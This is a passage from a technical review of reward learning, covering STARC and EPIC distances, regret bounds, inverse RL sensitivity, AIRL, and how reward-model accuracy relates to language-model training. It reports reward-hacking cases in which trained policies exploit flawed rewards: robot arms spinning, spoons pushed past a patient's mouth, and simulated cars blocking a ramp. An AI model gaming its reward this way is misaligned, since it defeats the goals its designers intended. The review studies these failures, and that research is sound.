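STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed to ignore every difference that cannot affect the ranking of policies in a given environment. One way to standardize a reward is

c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) ] − V(s),

where S′ follows the actual transition law and V is the value, under R, of some fixed policy such as choosing at random. The result is how much better action a is than what the fixed policy would do in s. Averaging over S′ removes any arbitrary division of the reward among destinations, and V removes the shaping.

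The version that Skalse and Abate use as their standard picks the equivalent reward with the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), divides by that norm and halves the distance:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖.

The distance d is sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two standardized rewards. It is 0 when the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at right angles as about 0.5 apart, but the formula gives 0.71. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

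The theorems concern worst-case regret. Let R₁ be the true reward, and consider every pair of policies in which the learned reward R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. Someone who trusts R₂ might replace π₁ with π₂ and lose J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). A distance is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all such pairs,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

A distance is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one such pair has

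J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

Completeness also requires two rewards to be at distance 0 if neither distinguishes between any policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

The proof of soundness resembles the argument for the 2ε bound on a single choice. If two standardized rewards assign every policy returns that differ by at most u, then choosing a policy with the wrong one loses at most 2u of return, because it can overstate the chosen policy's return by up to u and understate the alternative's by up to u. The proof of completeness is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the discounted number of times it makes each transition, and each reward is a direction in that space. If the directions of R₁ and R₂ differ by an angle θ,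 there are two policies with equal return under R₂ whose returns under R₁ differ by an amount proportional to sin θ.

Both constants depend on the environment, and Skalse and colleagues do not calculate them. For a single choice among n options, some algebra shows that U can be √(2n) under the standard version. With 200 options U is 20, so the bound guarantees nothing once the distance exceeds 0.05. Regret can in fact be high at distances just above this. Suppose 100 options are truly worth 1 and 100 are worth −1, and a learned reward gives 199 of them their true values but gives one of the bad ones 1.01. Its distance from the true reward is 0.07, and a system using it picks that bad option and has a normalized regret of 1.

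Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two sound and complete distances agree up to a constant factor, and conclude that we should not expect substantial improvements on STARC. This is true of the form of the guarantee, but the factor could still be large enough for one version to be much more informative than another. In their simulations of random environments, the choice of norm affected how closely the distance tracked regret.

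### Does EPIC bound regret?

Gleave and colleagues proved a regret bound for EPIC, and three years later Skalse and colleagues proved that EPIC is not sound. The two results are compatible because the EPIC bound compares regret with the size of the true reward, while soundness compares it with the range of returns that policies can attain. The size can be very large even when the range is very small, because it includes rewards for transitions that never happen and rewards that average out.

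For example, suppose one reward gives 1 for choosing L, another gives 1 for choosing R, and both also give 1,000 for moving from y to x, which is impossible. With equal weights on all transitions, the EPIC distance between them is about 0.001. But the only available choice is between L and R, so a policy that is optimal for one reward gets the lowest possible return under the other. The normalized regret is 1, and so is the STARC distance. The EPIC bound still holds, because a loss of 1 is small relative to a reward of 1,000.

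Skalse and colleagues prefer to compare the loss with the range. This seems right for rewards learned from choices, which usually have no natural unit. If the reward is in dollars, an absolute bound may be more useful, because losing one dollar is the same loss whether the range is large or small. Even then, it is odd for the bound to grow with payments nobody can receive.

EPIC gives no lower bound on regret under either convention. For example, one reward might be nonzero for only one action, giving 1 if the action leads to one state and 0.1 if it leads to another, while a second reward swaps these two values. Whatever the probability of reaching each state, taking the action more often is better under both rewards, so they rank all policies the same way even though their EPIC distance is positive.

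Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. If the next state is random regardless of the action taken, and rewards depend only on the state, then every policy earns the same return, so regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem because it is recalculated for each environment, and in this one it gives a distance of 0 between any two such rewards.

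### The four options again

In a one-step choice, the only harmless changes are adding the same amount to every option and rescaling, so standardizing a reward means subtracting its average over the options. With A, B and D on offer, the true values of 3, 1 and −2 become 2.33, 0.33 and −2.67. The values under N (3, 1.2 and 3.1) become 0.57, −1.23 and 0.67. Dividing each list by its L2 norm gives:

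| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | −0.75 |
| N | 0.37 | −0.82 | 0.44 |

Half the distance between these two lists is 0.76. The same calculation gives the other distances below. "Regret" is the normalized regret of a system that takes the option with the highest learned reward, and "worst case" is the largest normalized loss from any swap that raises the learned reward, including swaps between random mixtures of options.

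| On offer | N: regret | N: worst case | N: distance | F: regret | F: worst case | F: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, D | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| A, B, E | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| A, B, D, E | 0 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

The distances track regret rather than parameter error, which is 0.1 for N and 6 for F. N is much farther than F from the true reward when D is available, and much closer when E replaces D. Wherever the distance is positive, the worst-case regret is between 1.3 and 2 times the distance, so the constants in the bound matter little here.

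F's distance with A, B and D is 0.18, even though F ranks all three options correctly, because it misranks some gambles between them. F puts D at −308, so it ranks a sure B above a gamble with a 95% chance of A and a 5% chance of D. The gamble is truly worth 2.75 and B is worth 1. A system that can only pick one option outright would lose nothing from this error.

The last row shows the same limitation for N. Its distance is 0.31 because it still ranks D above A, but a system that finds the best option under N will choose E and lose nothing. Whether this ranking matters depends on the optimizer. A system that starts from A and accepts the first change that looks like an improvement under N may well move to D and stay there. STARC bounds the loss for every optimizer that only makes changes that look like improvements under the reward it is given, so the bound can be much too pessimistic for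 a particular optimizer.

### Using a distance in practice

Because STARC depends on the transition law, the distance between two rewards in training can differ greatly from their distance in deployment. The place and action rewards are at distance 0 while L leads to x, and at distance 1 after someone swaps the destinations. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for discount factors. For standard choice models, rewards that fit the same behavior under one discount factor can be at distance 1 under any other, provided actions affect what happens next.

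Skalse and colleagues reply that researchers can use the transition law of the environment where the system will work. They don't need to know that law exactly, because they can estimate V and the averages from samples. This works for a robot moving from one known warehouse to another. It helps less when nobody knows where the system will be deployed. In that case EPIC has the advantage of not depending on the environment, though its guarantee is weaker.

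All these distances also require a true reward to compare with. Benchmark builders usually have one because they wrote it. If the true reward takes substantial resources to evaluate, Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in once and comparing every learned reward with that. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.1 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward.

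Outside benchmarks, they suggest learning rewards by several methods and looking for clusters, arguing that a large cluster is more likely to be correct. But agreement is weak evidence when the methods share an assumption. If ten methods all assume that people have correct beliefs, and the people mixed up the two destinations, all ten will assign the reward to the same wrong place.

### When the learner's assumptions are slightly wrong

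A distance that nobody can compute can still be useful in theory for asking how far from the truth a learner could end up. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask this about learners whose choice model is slightly wrong. They call a model ε-robust to an error if a learner using it always ends up within ε of the true reward when people's behavior departs from the model in that way. They assume unlimited data, so there is no sampling error.

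Assuming the wrong noise level σ is a common error, but it does no harm here. A learner that assumes twice the true σ infers a reward twice as large, and STARC ignores scale. For other errors, Skalse and Abate show that the softmax choice model is ε-robust exactly when people behave like softmax choosers whose reward is within ε of their real one. At ε = 0.1, the two rewards can differ by about 20% of their size after harmless differences and scale are removed. (That figure comes from the longer paper; the shorter one gives half as much, which is inconsistent with the halved distance.) The condition is exact but rather circular, since checking it requires knowing how people's behavior relates to their reward.

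The learner's task is much easier if the reward it finds only has to give the right best policy in the same environment. The longer paper considers a version of softmax choice in which people value each action as if they would act perfectly afterwards. A learner using this model finds a reward with the right best policies whenever people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if the frequencies don't follow the softmax formula. A learner that assumes people always act optimally has no such tolerance for any error.

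The other results are discouraging. For any choice model in which behavior varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the choice probabilities can move the learned reward by almost the maximum distance of 1. Suppose σ is 1 and one option is better than another by 0.01, so people choose it 50.25% of the time. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.75%, the learner infers that the other option is better by 0.01, and the learned reward is the exact opposite of the true one.

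Skalse and Abate note that setting a minimum size for rewards does not help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping. In this example, though, the actual loss is a hundredth of the noise level, and normalized regret is 1 only because so little could be lost. The same mistake would be serious if people's choices were very noisy and the stakes were high.

Errors in the discount factor or the transition law can matter even when people have strong preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that if either is wrong by any amount, however small, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible for standard choice models. (For the discount factor, actions must have some effect on the next state.)

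Assuming the wrong discount factor can lead a learner to infer a reward that later causes bad decisions. Suppose people can pay 100 now for something worth 107.6 to them a year later. Their discount factor is 0.92, so investing is worth 0.92 × 107.6 − 100, or about −1, and most of them decline. A learner given the cost but assuming a discount factor of 0.90 infers a later benefit of 110, because 0.90 × 110 − 100 is also −1. If someone then corrects the discount factor to 0.92 but keeps the learned reward, investing appears to be worth 1.2, and the system invests on behalf of people who would prefer not to.

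The system would have made the right choice if nobody had corrected the discount factor, because its two errors would have cancelled. More generally, a system that plans with the same wrong assumptions the learner used will reproduce the observed ranking of actions in the original environment. The theorems apply when the learned reward and the true reward are evaluated under the same discount factor and transition law. The transition law is usually the same for both, because a system that learns by trial and error experiences the real one, whatever the learner assumed.

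A change in the transition law can cause trouble because two rewards with the same average for an action can divide it differently among the action's destinations. In Skalse and Abate's example, the ground is slippery, so a step to the right leads straight right or to either diagonal, each with probability 1/3. One reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for slipping diagonally. Both reverse the signs for steps to the left, and they predict the same behavior. If the ground is not slippery, the first reward favors going right and the second favors going left.

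Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in a choice model can lead to very large errors in the learned reward, and that people should be cautious about using inverse reinforcement learning to infer what others want. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that large errors are common. A single bad pair of rewards is enough to prove them, and the pair can be strange, such as one that involves a person who wants to slip. In the investment example, the learner's mistake is the error in the discount factor times the later benefit, 0.02 × 110 = 2.2. An error of 0.0001 would produce a mistake of the same size only if the later benefit were about 200 times as large, with the cost rising to match.

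Limiting the learner to plausible rewards might therefore restore some guarantees, as Skalse and Abate suggest. If the true reward is probably simple and the learner considers only simple rewards, the extreme pairs are excluded. However, the restricted set must still include the true reward.

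## Simulations in which the true reward is known

Simulations give some evidence on how often large errors occur, which the worst-case theorems do not establish. The experimenter specifies a true reward, hides it from the learner, and uses it to score both the learned reward and the policies trained on the learned reward.

### How closely distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures of the difference between two rewards. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, drew several random rewards for each, and compared 49,152 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the regret of optimizing one reward when the other is true. They then checked how strongly each measure correlated with that regret across the pairs.

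When all three used the L2 norm, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Using the transition law, as DARD does, made almost no difference by itself. A version of STARC that took into account how an action's average reward is split among the states it can lead to could do about as well as full STARC, but only with norms that give little weight to transitions that rarely or never happen.

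The choice of norm strongly affected some measures. Switching STARC to the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) raised its correlation to 0.873. One variant of EPIC divided each reward by its largest value, weighted by how likely the transitions were, then used the largest unweighted disagreement as the distance. Its correlation was 0.052, probably because most of the 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 conceivable transitions in these environments are impossible, so the largest disagreement is usually about a transition that cannot happen.

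These correlations come from pairs of random rewards. A learned reward usually resembles the true reward where there were data and differs from it elsewhere, and few random pairs have that pattern. The distances might therefore track regret better or worse for learned rewards.

In continuous environments, researchers also have to estimate the distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this with Reacher, a simulated robot arm that moves toward a target. They didn't halve the distance here, so it runs from 0 to 2.

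| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward plus random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| Extra credit for a second target | 1.26 | small |
| Random | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| Exact opposite | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but the first reward is equivalent to the true one, so its distance should be 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that sampling noise can only increase the distance, but this doesn't explain why the estimate for the opposite reward is too low. Independent errors in the two standardized rewards would explain both errors in the estimates, because they make any two rewards look less related and move every estimated distance toward 1.41. With this much noise, the estimates can rank rewards but are of little use in a regret bound.

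### Taking the training environment out of the reward

Other experiments test a learned reward by using it to train a new policy in a changed environment. Many of them use adversarial imitation. The best-known version, GAIL (Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, 2016), trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the learner's, and trains the learner's policy to produce actions that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. Once the two policies match, the classifier outputs 1/2 for every action, so it is useless as a reward.

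Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a classifier that has a reward-like function f inside it. Its estimate of the probability that an action came from the demonstrator is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)),

where π is the learner's policy. At the end of training D is 1/2, so f(s, a) = log π(a | s). This is the log-probability reward again, which has absorbed the training environment and favors L wherever L now leads.

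Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), splits f into a reward g and a shaping term:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

In the example where L leads to x, f must be about 9 higher for L than for R. Since g(s) can't depend on the action, the gap has to come from 0.9(h(x) − h(y)), so h(x) − h(y) = 10. Only one action is available at x and at y, so f must be 0 at both, which means g(x) − g(y) = 10 too. The method has recovered the place reward, and a system using g will choose R after the swap. But the method would recover the same g if the demonstrator actually cared about taking the left fork.

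The proof that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, requires a true reward that depends only on the state, deterministic transitions, and an environment in which every pair of states is linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Suppose a nurse always alternates between day and night shifts. No state can lead to both a day shift and a night shift, so the nurse's choices never show how much better day shifts are. A reward learned from those choices could lead to bad advice once the hospital lets nurses stay on days.

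Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward which works under every transition law must depend only on the state. This seems too strong, because shaping defined on full transitions is also harmless under every transition law.

The first test of AIRL used random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward and led to the best policy under a new transition law. A version whose reward could depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random. The reward that let the four-legged robot crawl with two disabled legs also came from state-only AIRL. The table gives the returns in that test.

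| Method | True return on the disabled robot |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL with a state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Earlier adversarial reward learning (two versions) | −43.4 and −44.8 |
| Keeping the policy learned by GAIL | −58.8 |

AIRL's return was still less than half of the return from training on the true reward. Without a measurement of the error in the learned reward, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from that error and how much from training the new policy.

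The state-only restriction can also reduce performance when nothing changes between training and testing. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL achieved a return of 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. The standard reward for this task includes a penalty for forceful actions, which a state-only reward cannot express directly.

Later results on the four-legged robot, known as the ant, were mixed. *f-IRL* (2020), which proposes a rival method, reports that AIRL did not match its published performance on the disabled ant, even with Fu and colleagues' environment code. In *oIRL* (2020), AIRL achieved a return of 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg but −11.6 on an ant with legs twice the normal length. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports better transfer from a hybrid of two policy-training algorithms, which suggests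 that some of the failures come from the training algorithm.

### Reward error and regret side by side

Few transfer experiments report both scores, but the sepsis experiment of Hao and colleagues does. The table compares their three methods at three noise levels for the new softmax policy, with results averaged over 100 runs.

| Method | Squared reward error | Regret, noise 0.05 | Regret, noise 0.2 | Regret, noise 0.4 |
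|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 5.6 | 0.171 | 0.0595 | 0.0554 |
| Two stages, then a correction | 17.3 to 18.6 | 0.168 | 0.0571 | 0.0547 |
| Both stages together | about 4.8 | 0.168 | 0.0570 | 0.0546 |

The corrected version's large reward error does not visibly raise its regret at any noise level, and its regret is almost identical to the joint method's. But the regrets in each column are all within about 4% of each other, so this experiment is stronger evidence that a large reward error can be harmless than that any one method is best.

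*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) measures only how well the reward is recovered. It compares a new method with Deep PQR, the anchor-action method, over 100 runs. With 200 demonstrations in which the anchor action was rare, the new method cut the squared error from 2.60 to 0.91 and raised the correlation with the true reward from 0.46 to 0.66. With 2,500 demonstrations and a common anchor, it cut the error from 0.70 to 0.60, but the correlation was 0.73 for both methods. The paper reports no returns, so it is unclear whether either improvement would change a decision.

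### Accurate comparisons and poor policies

Researchers often check rewards learned from comparisons against held-out comparisons. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that this check can be badly misleading. They trained rewards for three robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, labeled using a known true reward, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

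| Task | Test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost every example showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore increased as the signed distance to the mouth fell, and this distance keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with success in the data, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin. Under the learned reward, this policy scored 45.0, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4. Policy training had therefore worked, but the learned reward was far too high for this behavior.

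This is the problem with option D in a more realistic setting. The test comparisons come from the same source as the training data, so hardly any include the options a policy finds when it searches for a high score. Tien and colleagues also found that accuracy was a poor guide to which reward was better. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives a simpler example in a small grid world. A reward fitted to an expert's moves closely matched the true reward on those moves, but in a changed environment it would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares such errors to a known failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right during training, so agents can learn to run right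 instead of looking for the coin.

Removing irrelevant inputs helped a lot in the reaching task, because it left the learner fewer accidental correlations to pick up. But missing inputs can be just as harmful. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the robot, policies trained on the true reward still fed the patient 99% of the time, while policies trained on a learned reward succeeded 4% of the time. The latter brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, because the reward learner couldn't work out that spilling is bad without seeing the food.

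Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing policies for straying from the training data. They estimated the penalty with another learned function, which the policy also exploited, and performance got worse.

### Training a second policy from scratch

A policy can also perform well when its learned reward is inaccurate. In many systems, the policy and the reward are trained together, and people compare behavior that the policy produces. The reward then only has to guide this one policy from its current behavior at each stage of training.

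In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether such rewards, once frozen, could train a new policy from a random start. On HalfCheetah, they varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, always with 2,000 comparisons. Training the original policies for longer improved them but made the new policies worse. This is most likely because better original policies produced mostly good behavior for people to compare, so the reward was learned from few examples of the bad behavior that a new policy starts with.

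McKinney and colleagues also used a grid of two rooms, in which the agent should stay in the inside room. The original policies rarely went outside, so the reward there was mostly guesswork, and some outside squares got very high values by chance. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost no reward. When the researchers averaged five separately trained rewards, these mistaken high values shrank and every new policy did at least as well as the original. The averaging barely changed the original policies, so a researcher who looked only at them would have missed the improvement.

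In a smaller grid, McKinney and colleagues found that after about 400,000 steps of training, the learned reward moved farther from the true one in EPIC distance, but new policies trained on it did no worse. They warn that their tasks are simple and that what helps in them, such as averaging, may not help in larger ones.

More recent work has tried to collect comparisons where they are most useful. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a flawed, human-written reward and learn a correction to it. In their traffic simulation, for example, the flawed reward is the vehicles' average speed, and self-driving cars maximize it by blocking a ramp so that nobody else can join the highway.

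The method trains a policy on the current reward, then compares its behavior with that of a reference policy, which need not be very good. If the current reward scores something too highly, the trained policy will tend to do it, and the comparison will reveal the mistake. The method would have a learner with reward N compare D with A, the most useful comparison for that learner. When a comparison contradicts the written reward, the method favors lowering the score of the worse behavior over raising the score of the better one.

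Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this method on traffic, insulin dosing, pandemic lockdowns and a small gardening task, with three runs of each. By the end of the runs, the method matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. Several alternatives alternated between producing good and bad policies as they received more comparisons, because small changes in the reward caused large changes in the policy's true return.

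The repaired rewards also passed a retraining test, in which new policies were trained on them from different random starts. Longer training gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually made the policy worse in the insulin task. A reward can therefore pass a retraining test and still fail when a policy is optimized further than in the test.

### Simulated people who make mistakes

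The labels in most of these experiments come from a formula, so researchers can change the simulated person and see what happens. Tien and colleagues compared a perfect labeler with four others:

- one who follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1;
- one who gives less weight to earlier events, by 1% per step;
- one who skips a comparison if both options are bad;
- one who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

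Policies trained on the resulting rewards did much worse than those trained with perfect labels, even though test accuracy stayed high. For the Bradley–Terry labeler and the labeler who skips, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

The result for the Bradley–Terry labeler is surprising because the learner assumes this model, and the perfect labeler violates it. Noise of the assumed form helps when data are unlimited. Here the data were limited and the learned reward was a flexible neural network, and the noise did more harm than the perfect labeler's departure from the assumed model. The labeler who skips bad pairs never gives a wrong answer but leaves the learner with little information about bad behavior, much as McKinney and colleagues' well-trained policies did.

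The measured effect of noisy labels on reward distance depended on the data used to calculate it. When Tien and colleagues calculated EPIC on the data used to learn the reward, noisy labels appeared to bring the learned reward closer to the true one. When they calculated it on the situations that policies encountered during training, noisy labels moved the learned reward farther away. The second calculation is the relevant one for regret, but it requires training a policy first, which reward distances are supposed to avoid.

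People may also judge a clip by its regret, which is how far each action fell short of the best one available. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence from Knox and colleagues (2022) that regret fits people's comparisons of short clips better than total reward does. That would explain why someone approves of a clip of a car turning toward the hospital.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing complete trajectories. If two trajectories begin in the same place, the one with less regret also has the higher total reward, apart from luck. Complete trajectories are harder for people to compare, and one in the insulin task has 5,760 steps, but the simulated labelers don't have this difficulty. The labelers make noisy choices, whereas the proof that a repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference assumes noiseless answers.

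### Who decides what the true reward is

Knowing the true reward lets researchers find the cause of a failure. Tien and colleagues could train a second robot on the true reward, see it succeed, and conclude that the task was possible and that the learned reward had caused the first robot's failure. Researchers can't run this check with real patients, because nobody has a formula for what patients want.

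In a simulation, the experimenter writes the true reward, and regret measures only what that reward includes. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' pandemic task, the true reward includes the political cost of lockdowns and the flawed reward leaves it out. Optimizing the flawed reward keeps strict lockdowns in place even when few people are infected, which counts as a failure under the true reward. A health official who thinks political cost should not count would call the flawed reward the true one, and the same lockdowns would then have no regret.

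## Reward model accuracy and the results of language model training

People who train language models rarely have a formula for the true reward, so they cannot calculate regret. They usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer highest. The robots trained by Tien and colleagues failed even though their learned rewards were more than 90% accurate. With language models, accuracy predicts how well a reward model performs in some uses, but hardly at all in others.

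Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual way to build a reward model. Engineers start from a language model, make it output a single number r instead of text, and train it to keep

log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

small on average over the comparisons. A pair adds 0.13 to the total when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. This fits the Bradley–Terry model, so the reward model inherits whatever comparisons leave open about the reward.

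Reward models have two main uses. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the language model, called the policy, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Most of these algorithms also penalize the policy by β times the KL divergence, which measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

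In the four-option example, the more accurate reward leads to higher regret. Of the six pairs among A, B, D and E, reward N ranks four correctly (67%) and reward F ranks five (83%). But when all four options are available, N leads to no regret and F leads to a regret of 5. This is because F ranks the top two options in the wrong order, while N's two mistakes are both among the lower three.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

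In reinforcement learning, the effect of an error also depends on how often the policy produces the output in question. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze this for a single prompt with a finite list of possible outputs. Output y has features φ(y), and its probability π(y) is proportional to exp(φ(y) · θ). Training moves θ in the direction that raises V, the average learned reward, the fastest. The exponent φ(y) · θ, called the logit, then changes at the rate

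π(y) (r(y) − V) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) (r(z) − V) φ(z) · φ(y),

where the sum runs over all other outputs z. The first term raises the logit of an output that scores above average, in proportion to how often the policy produces it. The second term comes from similar outputs, so a high-scoring answer also raises answers that resemble it.

Two kinds of error are usually harmless. The first is a wrong score that is still below the starting average. The policy's average score, V, never falls in this idealized training, so the output's score stays below it and the output's own term always pushes its logit down. If the average is 0 and an output truly worth −0.9 scores −0.2, the policy will still produce it less and less. The error can do harm if the output is really the best one, or if it resembles high-scoring outputs so closely that making them more likely makes it more likely too.

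The second kind is an error on an improbable output, since π(y) multiplies its effect. Suppose the learned and true rewards disagree by at most Δ, and only on some set of outputs. Shang and colleagues prove that training on either reward gives nearly the same policy, within a total variation distance of ε, up to time T if the set's starting probability is at most

2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T)),

where B is the length of the longest feature vector. This limit shrinks very quickly. With B = 1, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, it is about one in two million at T = 1 and one in fifty billion at T = 2. An overrated output that starts out very rare can still take over if training lasts long enough, so the theorem is reassuring only about short runs.

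Reward model errors can also help training. In Shang and colleagues' example, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8, and all the others have a reward of −1. Suppose the outputs have unrelated features of length 1, and the policy starts with the probabilities below. The initial average reward is then −0.62.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Reward minus average | Rate of change of logit |
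|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | 1.62 | 0.016 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 0.8 | 1.42 | 0.284 |
| Each of 79 bad outputs | 1% | −1 | −0.38 | −0.004 |

The best output has the largest advantage over the average, but the mediocre output's logit rises more than seventeen times as fast because the policy produces it twenty times as often. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the best output becomes less likely even though its logit is rising. After about 12 units of time, the mediocre output has a probability of 90% and the best output has fallen to about 0.14%. It takes well over 1,000 more units for the best output to rise above 50%.

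Now suppose the learned reward wrongly gives the second-best output −1, an error of 1.8. Only the best output then has an above-average reward, and its probability passes 50% after about 50 units of time, far sooner than under the true reward. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

The same mechanism makes some moderate errors harmful. If a learned reward gives 0.8 to a common output that is bad under the true reward, training can stall there for a long time, even though the best output still scores higher. Shang and colleagues tested a related problem by training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers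 that satisfied both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. In some cases half credit worked and the stricter reward failed, so the model's initial probability of satisfying each constraint does not fully predict which scheme will work.

### The same error in best-of-N selection

Scoring the mediocre output −1 is a bad mistake in best-of-N selection, such as when a system draws four outputs from the starting policy above and keeps the one with the highest score.

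| Output selected | With the true reward | With the mediocre output scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 4% | 4% |
| Mediocre | 57% | 19% |
| Bad | 39% | 77% |
| Average true reward | 0.11 | −0.57 |

The best output is missing from 96% of draws, so the system must distinguish mediocre outputs from bad ones. Reinforcement learning can work without this distinction because it can make the best output common. Whether an error helps therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the reward.

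This helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N results so much better. In most categories of Malik and colleagues' benchmark, RewardBench 2, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, which closely resembles best-of-N selection. They tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 answers from the same language model, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and average task performance was 0.87.

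Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning on another copy of that language model, whose average score before training was 54.1. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models that performed about equally well. These language models roughly matched the 60.3 achieved by a standard method that learns directly from comparisons. The results were this close only for reward models built from the same starting model and trained on similar prompts. Some high-scoring reward models without these similarities gave much worse results.

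Shang and colleagues tried to improve the prediction by adjusting ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the starting policy's average, since training will probably make such answers rarer. They trained each of four language models three times with each of 13 reward models and measured the gain in true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted this gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation below roughly 0.55. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that neither measure is reliable than that one is better than the other.

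The "true reward" in this experiment is another reward model, ArmoRM. Accuracy means agreement with ArmoRM, and a gain means a higher ArmoRM score. If ArmoRM overrates long answers, for example, a policy that learns to write long answers counts as a success. Shang and colleagues found similar trends with a different reward model in this role and with a GPT model as the judge. The result is therefore less dependent on ArmoRM's quirks, but no people judged the answers.

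Accuracy does matter when it is very low. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, untrained language models agreed with human preferences only 43% to 52% of the time, and using one directly as the reward made the policy worse than it was before training. When the same model could read human annotations for each prompt, it became the strongest source of reward in the study. *CleanRM* (2026) compares methods that correct for mislabeled comparisons. On one safety test, four earlier methods raised the trained policy's score from 0.665 to between 0.689 and 0.749, and the new method scored higher. Better comparison data can therefore improve the trained policy, even though differences in accuracy among decent reward models predict little about its performance.

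### Equal accuracy and opposite results

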